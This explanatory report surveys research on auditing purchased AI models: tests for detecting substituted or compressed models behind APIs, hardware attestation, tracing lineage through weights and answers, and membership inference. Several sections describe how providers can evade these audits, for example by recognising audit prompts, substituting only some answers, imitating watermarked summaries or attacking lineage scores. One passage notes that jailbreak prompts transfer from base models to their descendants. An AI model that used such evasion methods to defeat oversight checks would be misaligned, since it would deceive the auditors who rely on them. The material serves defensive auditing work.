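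A failed test doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the MMD test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the test flagged the model about a fifth of the time.

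Cai and colleagues compared the MMD test with other methods an auditor might try, and looked for ways to defeat each one. One of those methods uses the log probabilities that some services return with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens.

| Method | What it can catch | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | A model from another family | Compression; a hidden instruction to give a different name |
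| A classifier trained to recognise each model's style | A different model (about 98% accuracy in earlier work) | Compression (about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing) |
| The MMD test | A compressed copy of a large model | Compressing a small model; substituting only some answers |
| Benchmark scores | A clearly weaker model | Compression; sending known test questions to the real model |
| Log probabilities | Compression and minor version changes | Not returning them |

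Their results for the MMD test are less encouraging than Gao's. The test detected compressed copies of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time. With larger models, the provider could escape detection by using the compressed copy for only a fifth of its answers. Benchmarks were no better at detecting compressed copies, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and a compressed copy scored 77.8.

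The rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues is harder for a provider to recognise, because it sends each prompt to the service only once and uses ordinary questions from real users. The auditor also collects 100 answers to each prompt from the reference model. It scores every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens stood, averaging the logarithms of those positions. Then it calculates where the service's answer ranks:

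r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer scores higher than 83 of the reference answers and ties with none, r is 0.83. When the service and the reference run the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so over 100 prompts the values should spread out evenly. If they bunch together, the service is running something else.

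Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over all proportions of substituted answers, from none to all. Against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, the rank test scored 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Against 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, both scored below 0.1. A provider could serve an 8-bit copy of such a model with little risk of discovery, though a copy that close to the original may also be good enough for most buyers.

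### Audits of resold closed models

When a developer keeps its weights private, an auditor can still check a reseller by comparing its answers with those from the developer's own service. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this for ten gateways, which resell many developers' models through one connection. They trained classifiers to recognise 24 models from their answers to 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography. The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97 per cent of the answers obtained directly from OpenAI. It recognised the same share from one gateway, but only 48, 35 and 13 per cent from three others.

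*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three resellers that offer models in countries where the developers don't sell them. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to a few chosen questions. At two of the resellers, answers to GPT-5 requests looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often such tests are wrong by setting up six endpoints, three serving the named model and three serving substitutes. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged the named model in 3 per cent of trials and missed the substitutes in 5 per cent. The MMD test's rates were 4.67 and 18.67 per cent.

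A buyer may get poor results even from a model that is correctly named. The fingerprint test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but through them the model answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google. The researchers couldn't establish why.

### Telling honest changes from substitution

The equality tests assume that the provider always runs the named model in the same way. But the provider may change the hidden instructions, the randomness or the reasoning time while still serving that model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run code. When an honest service ran Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning switched off, both the MMD test and the rank test rejected the service every time.

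Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because a larger sample makes a legitimate difference easier to detect. Loosening the threshold doesn't solve it either, because in these trials a threshold loose enough to pass the legitimate services would also have passed the altered models. Three legitimate configuration changes shifted the agent's behaviour by 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units, whereas three altered versions of the model shifted it by only 1.7 to 3.1.

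CertClaim instead starts from a list of the configurations that the provider may use, six to nine of them in the trials. The auditor runs the genuine model on coding tasks in each configuration and then gives similar tasks to the service. It compares several kinds of evidence, such as the order in which the agent edits and tests code, the number of calls it makes and its answers to separate test questions. For each configuration g, it combines all the evidence into one p-value, p_g, and it rejects the provider's claim only if

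max p_g ≤ 0.05

To pass, a provider needs only one permitted configuration that fits both the workflow and the test answers, so a dishonest provider can't pass by matching a different configuration on each.

CertClaim kept false positives within the 5 per cent limit, allowing for sampling error, in all 18 combinations of model, agent software and tasks, while the MMD test did so in only one. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, CertClaim caught 97 per cent of substitutes on average. It often missed blends that took up to a quarter of their weights' values from an earlier version of the same model. A provider could also evade it by recognising the separate test questions. When the genuine model answered half of them, detection of a 4-bit copy fell to 15 per cent.

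These results are for coding agents, and nobody has shown that the method works for a loan sorter. The lender can still list the permitted configurations in its contract, including the numerical precision and any hidden instructions. Without such a list, the vendor could blame almost any failed test on a routine adjustment.

### Marking the reasoning summaries

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to its answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) hide a mark in these summaries. Before the service opens, an auditor with access to each model picks a secret set of tokens for it, about 30 per cent of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the secret key to count the tokens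 from the named model's set and check whether the number is in the usual range for that model.

In trials with four small models, the method caught an average of 97.5 to 100 per cent of substitutions, depending on the subject, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Rewriting the summaries through another language cut the detection rate to 79 per cent on mathematics problems. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the marked summaries passed as the named model 63 per cent of the time.

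The method needs the provider's cooperation from the start, and it checks only the summary. A provider could use the named model to write the summaries and a cheaper one to produce the decisions, so the lender would still not know which model had produced an applicant's refusal.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce a signed statement of what they are running, called an attestation. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that the provider can't read or alter. The hardware hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The lender checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. This gives a hosted model much the same protection as a signed download, and the lender no longer has to infer the model's identity from its answers.

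The protection slows the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection slowed text generation by less than 3 per cent. The wait for the first token grew by 9 to 16 per cent, depending on the load. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model, each proof takes several minutes, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

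Attestation requires suitable chips, a provider willing to offer it, and software that outsiders can inspect, since the lender learns little from the hash of an unknown program. Someone must also publish the correct hash of the weights. A developer can do this without revealing the weights, so the method could work for closed models. The lender's connection has to end inside the sealed environment, or the provider could show the lender one machine and answer its queries from another. The lender also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Like a signature on a file, attestation doesn't show how the developer trained the model, which proofs of training are meant to do.

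### When there is no reference

A buyer that deals directly with the developer of a closed model has nothing independent to compare the service with. Without attestation, it can only check whether the service has changed since an earlier date.

Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to do this when a service returns log probabilities. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary a little from one request to the next, so the method averages them over many requests and compares the averages from two periods:

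S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

In laboratory trials the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks on one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

Monitoring of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these involved open-weight models, which buyers might expect to stay the same. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and asking the providers didn't settle the matter. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned log probabilities.

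The lender can apply the same idea to the loan sorter. When it accepts the system, it can store the scores for several hundred old applications, then resubmit them every week and test for a difference. A threshold of 0.05 would produce two or three false alarms a year. Lowering it to 0.001 would reduce that to about one in 19 years but miss more small changes. The vendor might recognise applications that return every week, so the lender should vary the selection and mix them with new ones.

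The stored scores can't show whether the sorter was release 2.4 on the day the lender accepted it. To check this, the lender needs a reference copy. The vendor has offered to install one on the lender's machines for a higher fee, which may be worth paying for this reason alone.

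## Tracing the earlier models it was built from

Fine-tuning changes a model's hash, so the lender can't use the hash to confirm that the loan sorter came from version 3.1 of the developer's model. It has to look for traces of that model that survive further training. Tests for these traces examine a model's lineage, the earlier models its weights came from.

### Why ancestry matters to a buyer

A fine-tuned model can inherit weaknesses from the model it was built from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which hostile prompts developed against a base model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models. Anyone can download the developer's weights, so a dishonest applicant could test wording on them until he got a poor application approved, then try the same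 wording on the lender. Some searches for backdoors also work much better when the parent model's weights are available for comparison. If someone later finds a flaw in a popular base model, the lender will need to know whether its sorter descends from that model.

In principle, licence terms also pass down from a model to its descendants. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. Uploaders had left empty more than half of the fields for a model's licence and for the method used to derive it from its parent. The researchers found that 34.8 per cent of the visible licence patterns (the sequences of licences from a parent to its descendants) were incompatible, and 36.8 per cent after they filled the gaps with predictions. Most often, somebody had released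 a descendant for commercial use when the original model was licensed for non-commercial use. If the vendor made that mistake, the owner of the original model could demand that it stop selling the sorter.

Some buyers also face limits on where a model comes from, such as the American-only clause proposed for US federal contracts. The dispute over Chinese models has grown since that proposal. CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that in August US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly questioned whether Chinese developers were "using stolen materials", and that Beijing objected to American threats of restrictions.

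### A base model that customers discovered

Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, as eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest.

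The users found out because Cursor had left the base model's name visible. A more careful supplier would have removed it. Cursor's choice of base was not unusual. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes several products that prominent American developers have built on Chinese open models.

### Comparing two sets of weights

If the lender pays for a copy of the sorter on its own machines, it can compare the sorter's weights with the developer's published ones. The comparison has three steps:

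1. Compare the architecture (the number of layers, their width and how they connect) and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.
2. Compare patterns in the weights themselves.
3. Compare the resulting score with the scores of models known to be unrelated.

Comparing designs and tokenizers can rule out a parent model more easily than it can confirm one, because developers copy each other's successful designs and many reuse a public tokenizer. The weights are better evidence. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they share a design and much of their data. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little.

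*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) gives a precise way to compare models. Most language models are stacks of residual blocks. Each block takes a list of d numbers, calculates a correction and adds it to the list. In the simplest case, it calculates the correction using two grids of weights, W_in and W_out, with a simple non-linear step between them. Leaving out that step and multiplying the grids gives a single d-by-d grid, M = W_out W_in.

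Training tends to concentrate weight along the diagonal of M in every model, related or not. The method therefore removes this shared part:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) · I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, and I is a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method scales each R so that its squared entries add up to 1, then multiplies the two models' R grids entry by entry and adds up the products. The lineage score is the average of these sums over all blocks, and it is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

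Suppose a block of the base model has an M with rows (3, 1) and (2, 1), and a separately trained model has one with rows (3, −2) and (1, 3). Without the subtraction, their similarity would be 0.65, mostly because both have large numbers on the diagonal. The subtraction leaves (1, 1) and (2, −1) for the base model, and (0, −2) and (1, 0) for the other. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0, −2, 2 and 0, which add up to 0, so the score is 0. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the base model, with rows (3.1, 1) and (2, 0.9), would score 0.999.

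The last step is to decide whether the score counts as a match. The tester scores the base model against several unrelated models of the same design and uses the highest result as the threshold. With n unrelated models, the chance of a false match is at most 1/(n + 1), if they are fair examples of unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury found seven for Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, so the limit is one in eight. The scores were much further apart than that limit suggests. None of the seven scored above 0.0004, while two ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.336.

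### Descendants and imitators

A developer can also copy a model's behaviour without its weights. In distillation, it trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Thakur and Khoury tested whether their score separates such students from true descendants, using small language models of about 30 million weights that they had trained themselves:

| How the second model was made | Pairs | Average score |
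|---|---|---|
| Compressed to 8 or 6 bits per weight | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned through a small add-on, then merged | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30 to 70 per cent of weights removed) | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled into fresh weights | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest score for any descendant was 0.855 and the highest for any other model was 0.004, so the test made no errors. But it included only three students and three original models, all tiny by commercial standards.

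A supplier can try to disguise a copied model by shuffling its internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged. Shuffling removed more than 93 per cent of the signal from a simple comparison of weights in four pairs of public models, but had no effect on the lineage score. Attacking the score directly was more effective. In small networks, Thakur and Khoury could push a descendant's score down to the threshold with a 1.5 per cent loss in performance, and reliably below it with a 12 per cent loss. A supplier determined to hide its base model might accept the smaller loss.

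The method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width. If the vendor had removed some layers to make the sorter faster, the lender couldn't use the method.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco, which sells security products, released a free tool for this job in April 2026. It first compares the two models' architecture. If that comparison is inconclusive, it combines five measures of the weights into a score from 0 to 1. One measure uses the distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model. The tool also reports on the tokenizer but doesn't count it toward the verdict, because unrelated models such as StableLM and Pythia share one.

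Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, with a threshold of 0.70. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the accuracy as 96.4 per cent, with a precision of 98.1 per cent (the share of reported matches that were real) and a recall of 94.6 per cent (the share of real matches found). These figures imply that the tool missed three related pairs and reported one false match. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed model, including those that another organisation had released under a new name.

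Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, either distilling a 12-layer model into four layers of half the width or rebuilding a model's whole vocabulary for a specialist field and training it further. These changes explain how the tool could miss a relationship, but not how it matched two unrelated models.

The accuracy figure is probably a little too high. According to the documentation of Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, Cisco used a 111-pair benchmark to decide how much weight to give each of the five measures. The accuracy was probably measured on the same pairs, since the number matches. If so, the tool was tuned on the pairs used to test it, an advantage it won't have on the lender's sorter.

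The documentation also shows that the tool reports a "Confirmed Match" when two architectures are similar enough, without comparing weights. Yet all seven of Thakur and Khoury's unrelated models had the same main dimensions as Llama 2. The lender should therefore look at the tool's separate identity score, which uses only the weights. The tool can also search for an unknown parent, but only among the roughly 150 base models in its database.

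Results from different tests aren't directly comparable because researchers disagree about which models count as related. Cisco's published definition includes distillation, so failing to match a distilled student to its teacher counts as an error for its tool. Thakur and Khoury would call the same result correct if the student had started from newly initialized weights.

### Testing a hosted model

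Without the sorter's weights, the lender can only compare its answers with those of other models. The previous section's tests for a swapped model detect any difference from the named model, so they would flag every fine-tuned descendant. A lineage test has to detect patterns that survive fine-tuning. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for these patterns in wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

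Capable models tend to agree on the right answer whether or not they are related, but a shared and unusual mistake suggests a common origin. Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from a public test of general knowledge and puts each one to the suspected parent with the options in four different orders. It keeps a question only if the parent gives the same wrong answer almost regardless of the order, prefers that answer by a clear margin, and differs on it from an unrelated model. The best 40 questions become the parent's fingerprint. The tester then puts them to the suspect model, again in four orders, and calculates

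A = (answers that match the parent's) / (40 × 4)

An unreadable answer counts as a mismatch. Selecting the questions makes related and unrelated models much easier to tell apart. With 40 random questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed with its own fine-tuned version on 32 and with an unrelated Qwen model on 21. With 40 selected questions, it agreed on 39 and 10, respectively.

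The main trial covered 770 pairs from 56 public models, of which 98 pairs were related. At a threshold that would falsely match 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the related ones, while the best of four earlier methods found 19.4 per cent. Much of that gap arose because the testers had to phrase their prompts differently for different models. When every model received plain text in the same form, Stemma found 89.8 per cent and the best earlier method found 81.6 per cent. In a separate trial where the researchers changed the suspect model's hidden instructions or the randomness of its answers, Stemma found 93.5 per cent of related pairs.

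The fingerprint requires the probabilities the parent assigns to each option. The lender can get these from an open-weight parent, but for a closed one it would probably need the developer's help. The trial also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but a vendor could train its model to answer well-known questions differently.

A more basic difficulty with the loan sorter is that it may accept only loan applications and return only "approve", "refuse" or "refer". Zhang and colleagues suggest that any fixed set of answers could replace multiple-choice options, and the sorter's three decisions are such a set. But the vendor fine-tuned the sorter to change those decisions, so they may be poor evidence of how the parent model behaves. The lender would do better to ask the vendor for a connection that accepts ordinary questions.

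### Choosing among many possible parents

With a false-match rate of 1 per cent, a lender that doesn't know the parent and tries 100 candidates should expect about one false match. A model can also have several ancestors, such as a base model and another firm's fine-tuned version of it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by testing all the candidates together and returning a set of likely ancestors.

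The tester sends the same prompts to the target model and every candidate, and measures how far each candidate's answers are from the target's. The null hypothesis is that all the candidates are equally distant on average:

H₀: μ₁ = μ₂ = … = μ_M

Here μᵢ is the expected distance of candidate i, and M is the number of candidates. For each candidate, the tester calculates

tᵢ = (candidate's average distance − average for all candidates) / standard error

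The candidate with the lowest tᵢ stands out most for its closeness to the target. As in the equality test, the p-value comes from reshuffling, but here the tester shuffles the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, recalculates the lowest t, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the p-value is no higher than a chosen level α (0.05 in the main trials), the tester moves the closest candidate into the set and repeats the test on those that remain. The procedure stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

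Suppose version 3.1 of the developer's model has an average distance of 0.2 from the sorter, and nine other candidates have distances between 0.58 and 0.61. The first round would almost certainly pick out version 3.1. If the second round gave a p-value of 0.4, the set would contain only that model.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set contains every true ancestor among the candidates with probability at least 1 − α. In trials on 455 small models with up to 3 billion weights, they looked for two true ancestors among 50 candidates. The set contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

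The "provable" guarantee holds only with enough prompts. The main trials used 100,000, and with too few, coverage fell below the promised level. The guarantee also doesn't cover ancestors missing from the list of candidates. Rejecting H₀ shows only that one candidate is closer than the others, which could happen because it had similar training. The researchers see the method as a way to narrow the list of candidates before a more intensive check.

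### Which model came first

None of these scores shows which of two related models is the parent. Two models fine-tuned from the same base would also look related, though neither descends from the other. This matters because only a child model inherits the other's flaws and licence terms.

Ogawa and colleagues infer the direction from the examples used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the answers it was trained on, and its descendants inherit part of that increase. For each task, the method calculates

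δ(f → m) = average over examples of (log probability under m − log probability under f)

It averages the log probability over the tokens in each answer. If f is the parent of m, δ should be clearly positive for the one task on which m received further training and close to zero for the rest. The score for f as the parent is

s(f → m) = largest δ − the greater of (second-largest δ, size of the most negative δ)

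For example, the vendor might make release 2.3 by fine-tuning the base model on loan records, then make release 2.4 by training 2.3 further on customers' letters. From 2.3 to 2.4, δ might be 0.5 for letters and 0 for loans, for a score of 0.5. From 2.4 to 2.3, δ for letters would be −0.5, for a score of −0.5. From the base model to 2.4, δ might be 0.5 for letters and 0.4 for loans, for a score of 0.1. The method would correctly choose 2.3 as the parent of 2.4. With more models, it picks the family tree with the highest total score.

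The researchers built 25 such trees, each with seven or nine models. With the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent for 74 per cent of models, compared with about 17 per cent for random guesses in a seven-model tree. With similar examples that hadn't been used in training, its accuracy fell to 55.8 per cent. A simpler variant reached 83.7 per cent with the training examples but only 50 per cent with the similar ones. The lender doesn't have the loan records the vendor trained on, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

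Even those figures assume that the tester knows the original base model and every fine-tuning task, and that no model is missing from the tree. The tester also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to given answers, which many hosted services don't return.

Dates will often help the lender more. If the developer published a signed copy of version 3.1 before the vendor began work, a strong match in weights can't mean that the developer copied the sorter. The sorter could still have come from an older version, or from another company's fine-tuned copy of 3.1. The vendor's own records would be the best evidence for ruling those out.

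### Publisher and country as a guide to lineage

Buyers who worry about a model's origin usually check who published it and where that company is based. In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut on Nemotron, a family of models from the American chip company Nvidia. The researchers work for Cisco and VAIL, which has its own fingerprinting method, so both employers have an interest in showing that such labels aren't enough.

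A buyer can trace much of the ancestry of Nvidia's models from its published documentation, without fingerprinting them. Of the 46 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue, 27 started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, nine from Meta's Llama and only ten from Nvidia's own. The catalogue isn't a random sample, but a buyer who relied on the publisher's name and nationality would have been wrong about the ancestry of most of these models.

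The researchers then tested whether traces of Qwen were still detectable after Nvidia's training. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. VAIL's method compares models by behaviour and uses the nearest 100 of 1,159, while Cisco's compares them by weights and uses the nearest 15 of 184.

| Weights that the Nemotron models started from | Qwen share of nearest models, by behaviour | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights |
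|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| Nvidia's own | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 14.9% | 12.0% |

On average, both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation implies. The models built on Nvidia's own weights behave more like Qwen than the catalogue average would predict, but their weights are no more similar to Qwen's than it would predict. This might be because Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance or differences between the catalogues.

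These averages don't identify an individual model's ancestry. By Cisco's measure, the Qwen share ranged from 7 to 33 per cent both among the Qwen-based models and among those built on Nvidia's own weights. A buyer who wants to trace a particular model should compare it directly with the suspected parent.

How much ancestry matters depends on why the buyer cares about origin. A lender worried that a foreign company could read its applicants' data should find out who hosts the model and who can update it. If the lender runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, with no connection to the publisher, the publisher receives none of that data. Ancestry matters more to a buyer worried about inherited flaws. Sanctions and purchasing rules may apply to the publisher regardless of the model's ancestry. A Nemotron model built on Qwen could pass or fail a rule that requires American AI, depending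 on how the rule defines "American".

### Where the trail stops

Distillation can pass a model's behaviour to another model without copying its weights. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers reports that the two Chinese companies trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models.

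If these accusations are true, comparing the weights would probably show no relationship, since a student normally starts from different weights. The student could still have picked up the teacher's mistakes and biases, and even traits that nobody can see in the outputs it learned from. Stemma's benchmark counts distilled models as relatives, so Stemma might detect the connection. But the lender couldn't tell from a high score whether the sorter was built from its parent's weights or trained to imitate its parent's answers.

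Even a confirmed parent may have an unknown history. Cursor's customers have known since March 2026 that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same weights, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data that Cursor added as undisclosed. If every test confirms that the sorter descends from version 3.1, the lender will know which developer's summary of training content to read, but not what it leaves out.

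## Working out what data it was trained on

Without seeing the training data, the lender can't tell which kinds of loan application the sorter should be able to handle, or whether the vendor's accuracy figure came from records used to train it.

### The range of valid inputs

A model works best on inputs that resemble its training examples, but it returns an output for any input. Suppose the vendor's loan records include nobody who earns a living from several short-term jobs. The model will still approve or refuse such an applicant, and its answer will look the same as any other.

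Engineers call the conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who build or study safety-critical systems such as automated driving. One had instructions to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and didn't know what that meant. Another could see only a model's inputs and outputs because its supplier didn't want to share the details. The interviews also suggested that the design domain often depends on what data is available. If so, the builder may never have chosen those conditions deliberately, and the data may be the only record of them.

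The lender could learn this range without the records, from a table of how many borrowers fell into each band of age, income and loan size and each type of employment. The table would show where the vendor had plenty of examples and where it had almost none.

### Test questions the model has already seen

Benchmark contamination occurs when a published test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so that the model's score partly measures memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company was dropping one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, partly because of contamination, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken.

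Only the developer knows for certain whether it trained on the public loan records that the vendor used as a test, but the lender could look for signs of this in the model's responses.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference means deciding from a model's responses whether a particular item was in its training data. The simplest method uses the loss. For a text of n tokens, this is

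loss = −(1/n) × sum of log p(token | the tokens before it)

Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss on a text suggests that the model was trained on it. The tester chooses a threshold and counts every text with a loss below it as part of the training set.

A text's loss also depends on how easy the text is to predict. A standard clause from a credit agreement will have a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on that agreement, because thousands of others contain nearly the same words. A rambling, misspelt letter may have a high loss even if the model was trained on it. The tester therefore needs to know what loss to expect on each text from a model that wasn't trained on it.

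Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the best-known way of doing this, the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The tester trains many reference models of the same design on random halves of a pool of similar data, so that about half of them have seen any given text. The losses of the two groups show what to expect in each case, and the tester calculates

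Λ = (likelihood of the target model's loss if it saw the text) / (likelihood of that loss if it didn't)

A ratio above 1 is evidence of membership. Suppose the reference models trained on a letter have an average loss of 2.0 on it, and the others have an average of 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group. If the losses follow a bell curve and the target model's loss is 2.1, Λ is about 20, which is fairly strong evidence. But a large language model may have been trained on the letter only once, among hundreds of millions of texts. The averages might then be 2.58 and 2.60, and a loss of 2.1 would give a ratio of only 1.3.

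Researchers often report a method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Carlini and colleagues argued that averages like this can hide a method's inability to identify any member with confidence. They preferred to measure the share of members a method finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members, for example one in a thousand.

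### Why early successes were misleading

To measure a method's accuracy, researchers need some texts that they know the model trained on and some that they know it didn't. Developers rarely publish lists of their training texts, so researchers often relied on dates. One popular test set, WikiMIA, treated Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as texts the model had trained on, and pages about events after the start of 2023 as texts it hadn't.

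Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that nobody needs a model to tell these two groups apart. Simply looking for dates in the text found 52.3 per cent of WikiMIA's members with 5 per cent false positives, already more than the best published method. A simple classifier based on the words in each text did better still. Similar "blind" guesses beat the best published results on all eight test sets they examined, including these four:

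| Test set | Measure | Best published method | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |

Even a one-month gap can make a difference. Scientific papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

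The lender could easily make the same mistake. If it compared the vendor's old loan records with its own 2026 applications, the sorter might respond differently to the two groups because wages and interest rates had changed.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a safeguard for models that work on tables of records, a situation similar to the lender's. The auditor repeats the whole comparison on a "blind" model that trained on entirely different data. Any success on the blind model must come from differences between the datasets, so only the extra accuracy on the target model counts as evidence. The method tests a dataset as a whole, which suits a lender that wants to know whether the model trained on a public test set, not whether it trained on one borrower's record.

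### Results with a fair comparison

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial on language models so far, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and split the data at random so that members and non-members came from the same source. In typical training conditions, where a model reads each text only once and the amount of text is matched to the model's size, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. It reached 0.753 for a model that read about 1 million texts instead of the 7 million usual for its size. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for one model, 713 were.

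Repetition makes membership easier to detect. When one model was trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Fine-tuning often involves several passes over a small dataset, and detection works much better on fine-tuned models. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, looked at the tokens that a model predicts wrongly, because it still gives the correct token a higher probability than expected if it was trained on the text. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found 66.3 per cent of members with 1 per cent false positives, compared with 17.5 per cent for the best earlier method. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 over six datasets,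 and about 0.6 for methods that didn't use a reference model. On one of those datasets, its method found 19.8 per cent of members with 1 per cent false positives.

These results suggest that an outsider could learn more about the vendor's loan records than about the developer's web pages. But the methods need the probabilities of individual tokens, which the sorter may not return.

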